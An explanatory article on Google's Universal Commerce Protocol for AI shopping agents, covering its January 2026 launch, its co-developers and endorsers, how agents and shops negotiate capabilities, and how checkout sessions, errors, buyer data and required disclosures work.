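# Google's Universal Commerce Protocol and shopping by AI agent

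## What Google launched in January 2026

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is an open standard for the messages that AI shopping agents and online shops send each other. An agent can use it to find out what a shop supports, open a checkout, hand over payment and track the order. Google announced UCP on 11 January 2026 in New York, at the annual conference of the National Retail Federation (NRF), the trade association of American retailers. It developed the standard with five companies: Shopify, whose software runs online shops for other merchants; Etsy, a marketplace for handmade and vintage goods; the furniture retailer Wayfair; and the general retailers Target and Walmart. Google's first use for UCP is a checkout in AI Mode, the conversational form of Google Search, and in Gemini, its AI assistant.

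A shopping agent is a program that uses an AI model to do some or all of the searching, choosing and buying for a person. The trade calls this agentic commerce. One agent may suggest three suitcases and leave the shopper to press "buy", while another completes a purchase alone, within limits the shopper has set. UCP allows both, but Google's first checkout is close to the suitcase example. Vidhya Srinivasan, who runs Google's advertising and commerce business, illustrated it with four phone screens: a question, a product listing with a buy button, an order to review and a confirmation (*What to expect in digital advertising and commerce in 2026*, 2026).

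### Why connecting each assistant to each shop does not scale

Online shops are made for people with browsers. To place orders reliably, a program needs an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that one piece of software accepts from another. Shops differ in their systems and in their rules for delivery, loyalty points and returns, so engineers have to build a separate connection between each assistant and each shop whose goods it sells.

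Without a common standard, each assistant needs a separate connection to each retailer. Two Google engineering leaders, Handa and Gupta (2026), called this the "N x N integration bottleneck" in *Under the Hood*. The trade journalist Luis Rijo (2026) calculated in *Explaining UCP* that 50 assistants and 50 retailers would need 2,500 connections. Under a common standard, each retailer publishes one description of what it supports and each assistant builds one client to read these descriptions, which makes 100 pieces of work. Adding a fifty-first retailer then takes one new description instead of 50 new connections.

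The figure of 2,500 is an upper limit, because no assistant needs every shop and a company such as Shopify can already connect all its merchants to an assistant at once. The saving is largest for retailers that run their own systems and want to sell through several assistants. Shops that adopt the standard can still work differently. "One protocol cannot force one workflow," wrote Handa (2026) in *Universal Commerce Protocol*, a set of slides from September. UCP has each shop declare which functions it offers, and the agent works with those. A second reason for a common language, according to Handa, is that AI models carry out purchases more consistently when they do not have to learn a different procedure for every shop. This is plausible, but the slides offer no measurements to support it.

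The Universal Commerce Protocol's *Core Concepts* defines the "platform" as the app or agent that acts for the shopper, such as Gemini, and the "business" as the seller whose systems respond to the platform.

### How UCP, MCP, A2A and AP2 divide the work

Google presented UCP as compatible with three other protocols, and the four do different jobs:

- UCP sets the content of the commercial messages, for instance what a request to open a checkout must contain and what the seller sends back.
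- The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a general way to connect an AI model to outside tools and data, of which a shop's checkout can be one.
- Agent2Agent (A2A) is a general way for one agent to pass requests to another, such as a shopper's assistant to a retailer's own agent.
- The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google launched in 2025, supplies signed proof of what a shopper has authorised an agent to buy.

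A UCP message can travel over MCP, A2A or an ordinary web API, and a request to buy a bouquet means the same thing over all three. The seller states which of these it accepts, and the platform picks one. AP2 is optional at checkout, and a purchase that the shopper confirms personally can go through without it.

### The checkouts that came before

Google launched after OpenAI, which had opened Instant Checkout on 29 September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), people in the United States could buy single items from American Etsy sellers without leaving a ChatGPT conversation, and more than a million Shopify merchants would be added later. On the same day, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the standard it used, the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), for anyone to use.

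Google's earlier attempt, launched on 13 November 2025, worked differently. A shopper chose a product, including its size and colour, and set a target price. If the price fell to that level, Google notified the shopper and, if they confirmed, bought the item on the retailer's website with Google Pay. *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping* (Srinivasan, 2025) lists Wayfair, Chewy, Quince and some Shopify merchants as the first eligible sellers.

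Microsoft came next with Copilot Checkout on 8 January 2026, three days before UCP. It lets people buy inside the Copilot assistant, and merchants could join through PayPal, Shopify and Stripe, according to Microsoft's *Conversations that Convert* (2026). Microsoft wrote that the feature was "beginning to roll out" in the United States, while Axios' *Microsoft turns Copilot chats into a checkout lane* (2026) reported that it was live there.

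Etsy's position that week illustrates the integration problem. Its sellers' goods were on sale in ChatGPT and were among the launch offerings in Copilot, and Etsy was helping Google write a standard for a third assistant. The dates also qualify Google's argument for UCP. ACP, an open standard for agent checkout, already existed, and Microsoft had said it was adopting it. A retailer that wanted to reach every large assistant in January 2026 might well have had to support two standards instead of building one connection.

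### What Google announced on 11 January

Srinivasan (2026), in *New tech and tools for retailers to succeed*, set out five things, at very different stages of readiness:

- The protocol itself, which Google published that day with documentation and sample code.
- A checkout on eligible product listings in AI Mode and Gemini, for purchases from American retailers with Google Pay, to come "soon".
- Business Agent, a chat assistant in Search that answers shoppers' questions in a retailer's own voice, live from the next day with Lowe's, Michael's, Poshmark, Reebok and others.
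- Direct Offers, an advertising pilot in which retailers can show a special discount in AI Mode to people who seem ready to buy.
- Dozens of new product-data fields in Merchant Center, the service where retailers upload their product data to Google, for such things as compatible accessories and answers to common questions; a small group of retailers would get them "soon".

At the conference, Google's cloud division introduced a separate suite that retailers can use to build their own agents, according to Constellation Research's *Google launches agentic commerce tools, Universal Commerce Protocol*.

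Only the first item on Srinivasan's list is a standard that other companies can use. The other four are Google products, and adopting UCP does not by itself give a shop a buy button on Google. Handa and Gupta told retailers that they would need an active Merchant Center account with eligible products and would have to submit an interest form before integrating. Google says on its help page that the protocol will be available in phases and that retailers must meet certain requirements to join the early access programme.

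Srinivasan also described UCP as working across the whole shopping journey, from discovery to support after the sale, but the first version covered only part of it. According to Handa's slides, the January release consists of checkout, payment and orders, and the functions for searching a shop's catalogue and filling a cart arrive with the April release. Google could manage without them because retailers had already given it their product data through Merchant Center. A new company with an agent but no such data had to find products another way before UCP was useful to it.

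### Co-developers and endorsers

Google named Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart as co-developers of the standard. More than 20 other companies endorsed it, and Srinivasan named ten of them: Adyen, American Express, Best Buy, Flipkart, Macy's, Mastercard, Stripe, The Home Depot, Visa and Zalando.

When Google announced UCP's endorsers, it gave no date by which any of them would adopt the protocol and mentioned no promise to avoid rival standards. In a typical statement of support to the press, Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, praised "open, interoperable protocols" and said that Mastercard was working with the industry to advance them, according to American Banker's *Google unveils new agentic commerce protocol for retailers*.

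Endorsing UCP commits a company to little, as the endorsers' other dealings confirm. Stripe had written ACP with OpenAI and was a partner in Copilot Checkout. Mastercard was bringing Agent Pay, its own system for purchases by agents, to Copilot while backing UCP, as EMARKETER's *Mastercard to support Google's newest protocol, integrates Agent Pay into Copilot Checkout* reported. A Visa service accepts payments through UCP, ACP and two other agent protocols. Half of the ten named endorsers are payment companies, and it is sensible for them to back every standard because they earn money on a purchase whichever protocol carries it. American Banker observed that payment companies had moved fast on agent shopping, while merchants, who wanted to keep their direct relationships with customers, had been slower.

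Retailers that endorsed the standard, such as Best Buy and Flipkart, still had to connect their systems before they could sell products through it. To sell on Google, they also had to qualify for Google's programme.

Co-development is a stronger tie, since these companies helped shape the specification, but it is not exclusive either. Etsy and Shopify were also working with OpenAI and Microsoft, and Walmart had announced a shopping partnership with OpenAI in October 2025. Of the five, only Walmart was not listed as a founding member of the Tech Council, the body that steers the standard. When Stripe, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce joined the council in April 2026, the Universal Commerce Protocol (2026) listed its founding members as Google, Shopify, Etsy, Target and Wayfair.

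### What worked on launch day

Accounts differ on whether anyone could buy anything through UCP on 11 January. *Target and Walmart bring checkout directly into Google's AI assistant*, a PPC Land trade report from that month, described the two retailers' integrations in the present tense and called them the first major implementations of the protocol. Rijo went further in September, writing on the same site that both retailers had switched on checkout in Gemini and AI Mode on 11 January.

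The retailers announced features that were not yet available. Walmart (2026) wrote that it and Google were sharing "plans to launch" a new experience, and in the same press release Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, promised that customers would have it "soon". Ten days after the launch, HomePage News' *Target Partners With Google To Boost AI Capabilities* (2026) reported that Target's shoppers "will soon be able" to buy in Gemini and AI Mode, and quoted Google's Ashish Gupta calling the checkout feature "coming soon". Pichai also wrote "coming soon" in a social media post about the launch, which Republic World's *'Online Shopping In Future Will Be AI-Driven'* (2026) reproduced. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported on 14 January that Wayfair's products would "eventually" appear with the new checkout.

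These statements show that PPC Land was wrong on this point. Its January report has other errors that suggest haste. For example, it dates Google's announcement of UCP to December 2025 and attributes a line from Walmart's press release to Target.

Shoppers could not yet use the new checkout on 11 January, but developers could try the protocol. Handa and Gupta had published a demonstration flower shop that a programmer could run on one computer. It includes an agent that reads what the shop supports, opens a checkout for a $35 bouquet and applies a discount code.

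Real purchases began a month later. On 11 February Srinivasan wrote that the checkout was "rolling out now" for goods from Etsy and Wayfair, with Shopify, Target and Walmart still to come. The next day Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Launches UCP-Powered Checkout* (2026) reported that two search specialists had seen it working, although the site's writer could not see it yet.

Other retailers followed later, and Walmart took a different approach. The clothing retailer Gap, which was not a co-developer, announced direct purchases in Gemini on 24 March, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). Target (2026), in a fact sheet updated on 18 June, told shoppers that they "can now" buy its products in Google Search and Gemini. Axios reported in March that Walmart was moving to put its own assistant, Sparky, inside Gemini and ChatGPT, and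 was among the retailers that let people browse in the chat and then pay on the retailer's own site. Walmart had hinted at this in its January press release, which promised an experience "built by Walmart" in which customers would buy in Walmart's own familiar surroundings.

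## How an agent and a shop find out what they can do together

Before an agent can buy from a shop, it has to know what the shop's systems can do, such as whether they can fill a cart, apply a discount code or take an order. Under UCP, the business and the platform each publish a file, called a profile, that lists the functions they support. The business then applies a fixed rule, with no bargaining, to find the functions that appear in both profiles, and the platform works with the result. The standard calls this process negotiation.

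Shopify says a merchant's list can include functions the merchant invented. The rules below come from version 2026-08-25, the newest release listed in UCP's *Announcements* (2026).

### What a profile contains

A business publishes its profile on its own website at a fixed path, `/.well-known/ucp`, so a platform can find it from the shop's domain. A platform can host its own profile at any secure web address but must include that address in every request. The current UCP specification puts the address in a header named `UCP-Agent` for ordinary web requests and in the request's metadata for MCP.

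Both profiles are short files in JSON, a common text format for structured data. They state the protocol version and can include public keys, with which the other side checks signatures. They also list payment handlers, the published specifications of how to collect and process each kind of payment. The rest of a profile uses four terms:

- A service covers one field of commerce, such as shopping, and groups the operations that belong to it.
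- A capability is one function within a service, such as cart or checkout.
- An extension is an optional addition to a capability. Handa and Gupta give discounts as an example.
- A transport is the technical route by which the messages travel.

A profile describes a company's systems and contains nothing about a particular shopper or purchase, so each side can keep a copy and reuse it for at least a minute, and often much longer.

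A platform may send a request without first reading the business's profile, but the business must read the platform's profile, or use a saved copy, before it answers. Because the request includes the address of the platform's profile, a new agent can approach a shop without registering there, which the specification calls "permissionless onboarding". Shops can still turn agents away. UCP recommends that they keep a list of approved platforms and limit the work they do for unknown ones, for instance by asking them to try again later while fetching their profiles in the background.

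### The four transports

Besides ordinary web APIs (REST), MCP and A2A, UCP has a fourth transport, embedded, which works differently because it involves the shop's own web page. UCP's *Core Concepts* gives the typical use of each:

| Transport | How it works | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| REST | The platform's server sends ordinary web requests to the business's server | Links between two companies' servers |
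| MCP | An AI model calls the shop's functions as tools | AI agents |
| A2A | The platform's agent sends requests to the business's own agent | Links between agents |
| Embedded | The platform displays the business's page, and the two exchange events while the shopper uses it | Showing a shop's own checkout inside an app |

To open a checkout over REST, a platform sends a request to `/checkout-sessions` under the address in the business's profile. Over MCP, it calls a tool named `create_checkout`. The list of items is the same in both because UCP does not let a transport define its own fields. Each transport supplies only the names of the operations and uses shared definitions for the content, which keeps the REST and MCP forms of a checkout consistent.

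The specification has no error code for a business and a platform that share no transport. In that case, the platform has no address it can use, so it cannot send the request.

### How a name shows who published a capability

The full name of the checkout capability is `dev.ucp.shopping.checkout`. It consists of an internet domain written backwards (`ucp.dev` becomes `dev.ucp`), the service and the capability. Whoever owns a domain controls the names that begin with it, so UCP needs no central register of names. For example, Shopify can publish `dev.shopify.catalog` without asking anyone. The standard's governing bodies control the names that begin with `dev.ucp`.

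Each capability has a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields its messages may contain. The platform downloads the schemas for the capabilities it shares with the business and combines them. If both support the discount extension, for example, the combined checkout schema includes a section for discount codes. The platform then checks every request and response against the combined schema.

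A forged schema could therefore change what counts as a valid checkout. To prevent this, UCP requires the publisher to serve the schema from a domain that matches the capability's name. The platform takes the host from the schema's web address, reverses it and compares it with the start of the name. The same check applies to services and payment handlers that have schemas. The specification includes these cases:

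| Name | Host of the schema | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `dev.ucp.shopping.checkout` | `ucp.dev` | Accept |
| `dev.ucp.shopping.checkout` | `shopping.ucp.dev` | Accept |
| `dev.ucp.shopping.checkout` | `evil.example` | Reject |
| `com.examplecorp.pay` | `example.com` | Reject |
| `com.example.pay` | `cdn.example.com` | Reject |

The check compares whole parts of the name, so the owner of `example.com` cannot claim `com.examplecorp.pay`, even though the first letters match. The last case fails because `com.example.pay` does not begin with `com.example.cdn`, even though one company may own both the name and the host. When a check fails, the platform must not download the schema and must treat the capability as absent.

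A match proves "provenance, not trust", in the specification's words. Suppose a swindler owns the domain `bargains.example` and publishes a capability named `example.bargains.shopping.guarantee`, with its schema on that domain. The capability passes the check, but the guarantee may still be worthless. The swindler cannot publish it under a name that belongs to Shopify or UCP, though. Each platform decides for itself which publishers' capabilities to support.

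The check can fail when a hosting service lets unrelated customers publish under one domain. It treats that domain like any other, so one customer may pass for another. Under UCP, publishers should use only a domain that they alone control.

### How the business finds the common set

The platform and the business need a common protocol version before they can compare capabilities. The business's main profile gives its current version and can link to complete, separate profiles for older ones. The platform picks a version that both support, preferably the newest, and uses only that version's profile.

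The business then works out the shared capabilities, a calculation that UCP calls the intersection algorithm:

1. Keep every capability whose name appears in both profiles.
2. For each of these, choose the latest version that both sides list. If they have no version in common, drop the capability.
3. Drop every extension that has lost its parent, meaning the capability it extends. An extension with several parents needs only one of them.
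4. Repeat step 3 until nothing more drops out.

The versions in step 2 have to match exactly, because UCP does not assume that a later version works with an earlier one. Suppose a shop supports the March and June versions of a loyalty extension. An agent that supports the March and September versions will use March, while an agent that supports only September can't use the extension. This step matters mostly for extensions from outside companies, since all of UCP's own capabilities in the August release carry the same date.

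Suppose a shop offers cart, checkout, discount, fulfilment (the choice of delivery options) and a gift-wrap extension that its software supplier wrote. An agent supports cart, discount and gift wrap, in the same versions as the shop.

| Capability | Extends | Agent supports it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | Nothing | Yes | Stays |
| Checkout | Nothing | No | Drops out at step 1 |
| Discount | Cart or checkout | Yes | Stays, because cart is enough |
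| Fulfilment | Checkout | No | Drops out at step 1 |
| Gift wrap | Fulfilment | Yes | Drops out at step 3, because fulfilment has gone |

Only the cart and discount capabilities remain, so the agent can fill a cart and apply a discount code but cannot place the order. If the agent tries to open a checkout, the business must reply that they have no compatible capability for checkout. The business can add a link to its own checkout page, where the shopper can finish the purchase.

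Step 4 matters if the agent also supports fulfilment but still lacks checkout. Four names then match: cart, discount, fulfilment and gift wrap. The business removes fulfilment because checkout is missing. Gift wrap may survive the first pass because its parent, fulfilment, was still there when the pass began. The repeat pass then removes it.

The result also depends on an extension's parents. *Core Concepts* lists checkout as the only parent of fulfilment. Shopify's *Agent profiles and UCP negotiation*, a guide for developers, includes test profiles in which fulfilment extends both cart and checkout. If the shop in the example did the same, an agent with cart, discount, fulfilment and gift wrap would keep all four.

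One more check follows when the platform downloads the schemas. An extension can specify which versions of the protocol and of its parent capabilities it needs. If the chosen versions fall outside that range, the extension is excluded, along with any extension that depends on it.

The business repeats the outcome in each response but lists only the capabilities relevant to the request. For example, a reply about a cart may list cart and discount, but it leaves out checkout and orders even if both sides support them.

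Shopify's test profiles show how much a short list restricts an agent. One declares only checkout. The negotiation succeeds, but the tools Shopify then provides have no input fields for delivery or discounts. In another profile, the fulfilment extension has a version date in 2099. Shopify drops fulfilment and keeps the rest, so a single mismatch does not end the negotiation.

### What happens when negotiation fails

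A web server answers each request with a three-digit status code. Codes in the 200s mean that it handled the request, and codes in the 400s mean that something was wrong with it. UCP uses them as follows when the platform connects over REST:

| Problem | Error code | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The address of the platform's profile is missing or invalid | `invalid_profile_url` | 400 |
| The business cannot download the profile | `profile_unreachable` | 424 |
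| The profile is not valid JSON or breaks the schema | `profile_malformed` | 422 |
| The business does not support the protocol version | `version_unsupported` | 422 |
| The two sides share no usable capability | `capabilities_incompatible` | 200 |

When the two lists do not overlap, UCP still returns a status of 200 because the exchange itself worked. The business obtained the platform's profile and compared the lists, so the specification classes the result as a business outcome. A 424 means the business did not obtain the profile and could not make the comparison, so UCP counts it as a transport error.

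A platform can reasonably retry after a 424, because the server that holds its profile may be back up. Retrying after `capabilities_incompatible` won't help until one of the parties changes its profile.

An unsupported protocol version fits this scheme badly, because the business returns status 422 even though here too it has read the profile and reached a clear answer. The specification is inconsistent, first describing incompatible versions as a negotiation failure and then grouping them with transport errors. One possible justification for the 422 is that a platform on an unknown version might not understand a normal UCP reply.

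In all these cases the shop can include a link to its website. UCP recommends linking to the page closest to what the shopper was doing, such as the cart, a product or a set of search results, with the home page as a last resort. The agent can then send the shopper there, where the shop may still make the sale.

Companies can add their own errors. Shopify rejects an oversized profile with the code `profile_too_large`, which is not in UCP's table of negotiation errors. UCP does advise businesses to limit the size of the files they accept, and suggests a limit of at least 128 kilobytes. The profiles in its documentation are under 5 kilobytes.

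### How the rules changed during 2026

UCP has had four releases, on 11 January, 23 January, 8 April and 25 August 2026. The 11 January release had a simpler form of negotiation than the April release, although some of the changes may have come in the 23 January release.

| | 11 January | 8 April | 25 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching of capabilities | By name only | By name, then latest shared version | The same, but all of UCP's own capabilities carry the release date |
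| Parents of an extension | One | One or more | One or more |
| Older protocol versions | No separate profiles | A separate profile for each | A separate profile for each |
| Failed negotiation | One general error response | Separate codes for each problem | The same codes |
| Web addresses that must match the name | Schema and documentation | Schema and documentation | Schema only |
| If they do not match | Platform should reject | Platform should reject | Platform must reject |

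The January algorithm ignored the versions of individual capabilities, so a shop and an agent that both listed a loyalty extension would have counted as compatible even if the shop had since changed the extension's fields. Allowing an extension to have several parents became useful once UCP had a cart as well as a checkout, because the same discount extension could then apply to either.

The August release also added loyalty benefits, local fulfilment and a search for store locations, according to Handa's slides. Search Engine Journal's *UCP Releases Spec Update With Schema Changes* reports that agents can now look up a shop's opening hours and order goods by weight, but that the release did not make grocery ordering available in any AI assistant. Some of the changes were incompatible with earlier versions. UCP restructured the fulfilment schemas, replaced the fixed fields for a buyer's consent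 with a more flexible format and moved the signing keys in each profile into a single set. How much work this means for a retailer depends on which of these features it uses.

UCP's *Versioning* explains that a version's date marks the last incompatible change. The maintainers announce such changes two weeks before merging them. They can later add compatible improvements to a release without changing its date, so two companies using version 2026-08-25 may have slightly different copies. The maintainers consider this safe because the older copy lacks some additions but does not normally conflict with the newer one.

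The August announcement also mentions "independent capability versioning", but only outside companies can version their extensions independently. UCP's own capabilities all move to the new date with each release, even if their schemas have not changed.

An agent has to read a shop's list of capabilities to learn whether it offers something new, because a shop can support a recent version without offering the newest functions. After the August release, Shopify announced that its merchants' storefronts now supported version 2026-08-25 but that their capabilities had not changed. Each business also decides when to stop supporting an old version. Shopify's guide uses 2026-01-11, the version Google launched with, as its example of an unsupported version.

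### What a match leaves open

Negotiation cannot verify that a shop's product data is true. A schema can require the price to be a whole number of cents and the description to be text, but it cannot check whether a "waterproof" jacket leaks. A signature proves who sent the description and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the description is true. The August version has structured fields for return and warranty terms, which make them easier for an agent to compare, but the business writes the terms and the protocol cannot check that it honours them.

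A profile is also a company's own description of its systems. UCP's maintainers certify that the parts of each release work together, but the negotiation does not test whether a shop's checkout works, so an agent may find out only when it tries to buy something.

A match also doesn't mean that a particular order will go through. The goods may sell out, the bank may refuse the payment or the shop may suspect fraud. The August release lets a business state some of its conditions in advance, which UCP calls request constraints. For instance, a shop might specify that the next request must order exactly 100 screws or that a card payment must include a billing address. The platform can check its request against these conditions before sending it and avoid a refusal. The constraints don't cover stock, fraud checks or payment approval, because these can change from one moment to the next.

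A platform can also agree to support an extension and later object to how a shop uses it. In one of the specification's examples, a shop grants a student discount provisionally and asks the platform to have the shopper verify their status at a given web address. By negotiating the extension, the platform has accepted this procedure in general, but it may still refuse to open an address it does not trust.

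## How a checkout runs, from item to order

If the platform and the business both support checkout, the platform can open a checkout session, which is the business's record of one purchase in progress. The session contains an identifier, the items, the currency, the totals, links to documents such as the shop's terms of service, and a status. The platform changes this record by sending requests to the business. A session expires after six hours unless the business sets another time, according to the *Checkout Capability* part of the UCP specification.

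### The five operations

| Operation | Effect |
|---|---|
| Create | Opens a session for the chosen items |
| Get | Returns the latest state of the session |
| Update | Replaces the contents of the session |
| Complete | Submits the payment and places the order |
| Cancel | Ends a session that has not yet produced an order |

An update replaces the whole session. An agent adding a vase to a bouquet has to resend the bouquet too, or the session will contain only the vase.

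Google's *Native checkout REST API implementation*, a guide for retailers, describes Google's checkout, where the shopper's clicks trigger most of these requests. When the shopper clicks "Buy now", Google creates a session and sends the items with only the city, state and postcode, which is enough for the shop to estimate tax and delivery. In the guide's example, running shoes and a T-shirt cost $125, and fees, delivery and tax bring the total to $145.99. When the shopper changes the delivery address from Sunnyvale to nearby Mountain View, Google sends an update and the total rises to $147.69.

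When the shopper clicks "Pay with GPay", Google sends another update with the name, contact details and street address. If the update succeeds, Google completes the checkout. A shopper who leaves before clicking the button therefore gives the shop no email address through this session.

UCP's text is inconsistent about when a platform should open a checkout session. In one passage, the platform opens it as soon as the shopper puts an item in a cart, and in another, when the shopper shows an intention to buy, for instance by clicking "Buy". Shopify recommends the later point, advising agents to make changes in a cart and create a checkout when the buyer is ready. It also limits checkout requests more strictly than cart requests.

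### The flower shop in cents

UCP gives amounts in a currency's minor units, so $35 is 3500. The demonstration shop that Handa and Gupta published at the launch shows what the two sides send:

1. The agent asks for one `bouquet_roses` and gives the buyer's name and email address.
2. The shop opens a session with a total of 3500 and the status `ready_for_complete`.
3. The agent updates the session, sending the bouquet again with the discount code `10OFF`.
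4. The shop takes off 350 and returns a total of 3150, or $31.50.

The agent identifies the product and quantity but never sends a price. The shop looks up the price and other details itself, so an agent cannot get a cheaper bouquet by stating a lower price. If the shop rejects a discount code, it sends a message explaining why. It can also apply discounts without a code.

The demonstration is simpler than a real purchase. The agent gives no delivery address, yet the shop treats the order as ready, and the demonstration ends before anyone pays.

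The launch example also lists the discount as 350, but UCP has since adopted a rule that requires a negative number, -350. A platform may check the shop's sums by adding up the lines. The stated total of 3150 is 3500 - 350, but with a positive 350 the lines add up to 3850. A platform that finds such a mismatch must still display the shop's figures, but it must not complete the purchase on its own.

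UCP makes the shop responsible for the totals because the shop has to follow local rules on taxes and fees. The platform must show every main line in the sequence the shop sent, without hiding or merging any. The shop can still group its charges. In one example, a $5.49 line called "Fees" combines a $3.99 service fee and a $1.50 recycling fee. The platform should show that breakdown but does not have to.

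Similar rules apply to goods sold by weight. A pound and a half of bananas at 79 cents a pound comes to 118.5 cents, which the shop rounds to 119, and the platform has to use the shop's figure. If an agent orders 2.75 pounds of screws from a shop that sells them by the kilogram, the shop can convert the order to 1.25 kilograms, provided it adds a warning, or it can refuse the change.

### What the idempotency key prevents

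Each of the agent's checkout requests in the flower-shop example has an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the shop recognise a repeated request. Suppose the agent asks the shop to complete the bouquet order, but the connection fails before the reply arrives, so the agent has no confirmation that the shop took the order. If the agent sent the request again without a key, the shopper might pay for two bouquets. When the second request has the same key as the first, the shop can return the first result without placing a new order.

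According to an unofficial copy of the web-request rules in *Checkout Capability*, a shop that receives a key must store it with the result for at least 24 hours and must refuse a request that reuses the key with different contents. The copy recommends that shops support these keys but does not require it.

The August version of UCP adds that if the reply to a completion request is lost, the platform should first look up the session with Get. It may repeat the request, with the same key, only if the session does not show whether the shop processed the original.

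The key cannot protect a shopper if an agent opens two sessions for the same bouquet. The shop would receive two requests with different keys and have no reason to treat one as a repeat.

### The six statuses

The business sets the status of a session, and the status determines what the platform should do next:

| Status | Meaning | What the platform does |
|---|---|---|
| `incomplete` | Something is missing or wrong | Reads the shop's messages and tries to fix the problem with an update |
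| `requires_escalation` | The shopper has to do something that the platform cannot do through the API | Fixes what it can, then sends the shopper to the shop's page |
| `ready_for_complete` | The business has everything it needs | Can complete the checkout |
| `complete_in_progress` | The business has accepted the request and is processing the order | Checks the session with Get and sends no further updates |
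| `completed` | The business has placed the order | Can no longer change the session |
| `canceled` | The session has expired or is invalid | Starts a new session if the shopper still wants the goods |

A session can go back and forth between `incomplete` and `requires_escalation` as the platform fixes some problems and the shop finds others. Some purchases skip `complete_in_progress` because the shop places the order immediately.

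In the August version, the platform may try to cancel while the shop is processing an order only if it has no other way to continue, such as sending the shopper to the shop's page. The order may go through while the cancellation request is on its way, so the platform must not treat the session as cancelled until the shop reports that status. Otherwise, an agent could buy the same goods elsewhere and leave the shopper with two orders.

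### Which problems the agent can fix

When something is wrong, the shop sends an error message with one of four severities:

| Severity | Meaning | What the platform does |
|---|---|---|
| `recoverable` | The platform can deal with the problem itself | Corrects the data and sends an update |
| `requires_buyer_input` | The shop needs information that its API cannot collect | Sends the shopper to the shop's page |
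| `requires_buyer_review` | The order is complete, but the shopper has to approve it under the shop's policy or the law | Sends the shopper to the shop's page |
| `unrecoverable` | There is no session to work on, for instance because everything is sold out | Starts again with other items or sends the shopper to the shop's page |

UCP recommends the severity "recoverable" for sold-out items, addresses the shop cannot deliver to and failed payments. The agent will often have to ask the shopper for a different product, address or card, but it can do so without leaving the conversation.

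The specification includes an example with three errors at once. The phone number has the wrong format, the shopper has to choose a delivery slot, and the shop wants additional verification because the order is above $500. The platform handles them as follows:

1. It checks for unrecoverable errors and finds none.
2. It finds the phone number among the recoverable errors. The message points to the exact field, so the agent can rewrite the number in the international format and send an update.
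3. It reads the shop's new reply, in which the delivery slot and the verification remain.
4. It sends the shopper to the shop's page, with the explanation that the order still needs information.

The shopper can then choose the slot and complete the verification in one visit. Under UCP, platforms should fix recoverable errors before the handoff, so the shopper doesn't also have to correct the phone number.

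The delivery slot needs a handoff only because this shop's API cannot collect it. The $500 limit is the shop's own policy, and another shop could set a different limit or none. The same agent may therefore get much further through a purchase at one shop than at another, even if both support UCP checkout.

A shop that sets `requires_escalation` must provide a link, in the `continue_url` field, to the page where the shopper can finish the checkout. UCP recommends, but does not require, that this page keep the items and details the agent entered. If it doesn't keep them, the shopper has to start again.

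### Who places the order

An agent may add items, choose a delivery address and otherwise prepare an order. It must then hand the session to what UCP calls a "trusted and deterministic UI", where the shopper reviews the details and places the order. A deterministic interface is a programmed screen that always shows the same data in the same way. A chatbot's reply doesn't qualify, because an AI model generates it anew each time and may get the price or the address wrong.

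Purchases that use AP2 are the one exception. When both sides support UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, the platform must supply AP2's signed proof of authorisation, called a mandate, and the shop must reject any completion request without one. Neither side can go back to an ordinary checkout during that session.

The exception may be narrower than it looks. UCP promotes AP2 as a way for autonomous agents to buy within limits set in advance, but the extension has the platform produce the mandate when the user confirms the purchase. A platform that signs for the shopper also still needs "explicit user consent from trusted, deterministic channels". The two descriptions are compatible if the shopper can give this consent beforehand by setting the limits through such a channel.

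Without AP2, the agent can find the bouquet, open the session, apply the discount code and correct the phone number, but a person makes the purchase. The platform's software then sends the completion request. In Google's checkout, the shopper clicks both "Buy now" and "Pay with GPay", so the AI model may only have suggested the product.

However, the shop cannot see the shopper click. A completion request contains payment details and may include data about the shopper's device and the advertisement that led to the sale, but the basic version has no field for proof that a person confirmed the order. Unless the payment method supplies that proof, the shop has to trust the platform to follow the rule.

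### What the shop learns about the shopper

A platform can send four kinds of information about the shopper and the visit:

| Field | Contents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| `buyer` | Name, email address, phone number | What the shopper reports |
| `context` | Region, language, currency, purpose of the purchase, claims to special prices | The shopper's preferences and claims |
| `signals` | Internet address, type of browser or app | What the platform observes, or what a third party attests |
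| `attribution` | The advertising campaign or click that led to the sale | The platform's own records |

The shop should treat context as provisional. For example, it can estimate delivery costs from a postcode until it has a full shipping address. Context should not identify the shopper. The platform can start with a country and add detail as the purchase advances. One field describes the shopper's purpose in plain words, such as "looking for a gift under $50". This can help a shop recommend suitable products, but it also reveals the shopper's budget, which is relevant to the dispute over personalised pricing.

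Platforms send the shop signals to help it detect fraud. A thief with a stolen card can lie about where they are, so UCP forbids platforms from passing on a shopper's own claims as signals. In Google's guide, the signals in a request to complete a checkout include the shopper's IP address and fields for the results of card checks, such as whether the security code matched.

### Prices that depend on a claim

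Context can also include eligibility claims, for instance that the shopper belongs to a loyalty scheme or will pay with the shop's own card. The claim names the benefit but must not identify the person. A shop can offer a lower price or access to members' products without waiting for proof. If it doesn't recognise the claim, it must let the checkout continue without the benefit and should notify the shopper.

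Before the purchase can go through, every claim the shop has accepted must be verified or withdrawn. The April version of UCP's *Checkout Capability* gives a store card as an example. The platform claims the cardholder's benefit and the shop applies the member price, but at completion the shopper's payment details are for another card. The shop returns a recoverable error. The shopper can switch to the store card, or the platform can withdraw the claim and get a new price.

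A shop may also check a claim earlier. In the August version's student discount example, the shop keeps the session `incomplete` until the student proves their status or the platform withdraws the claim. Either check stops a shopper from buying at a member price without proving the claim, but the early one is better for the shopper, who learns the real price before trying to pay. An agent that quotes a member price in conversation should therefore say that it is provisional, although the shopper will see the shop's current total on the review screen.

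### Warnings the platform must show

Shops often have to show safety warnings or legal notices next to a product. An AI assistant that summarises a product page might leave these out, so UCP lets the shop mark a warning as a disclosure. The platform must then show the text beside the item it concerns, along with any warning symbol, and must not hide or collapse it. The platform must also show ordinary warnings, but it can put them elsewhere on the screen and let the shopper dismiss them.

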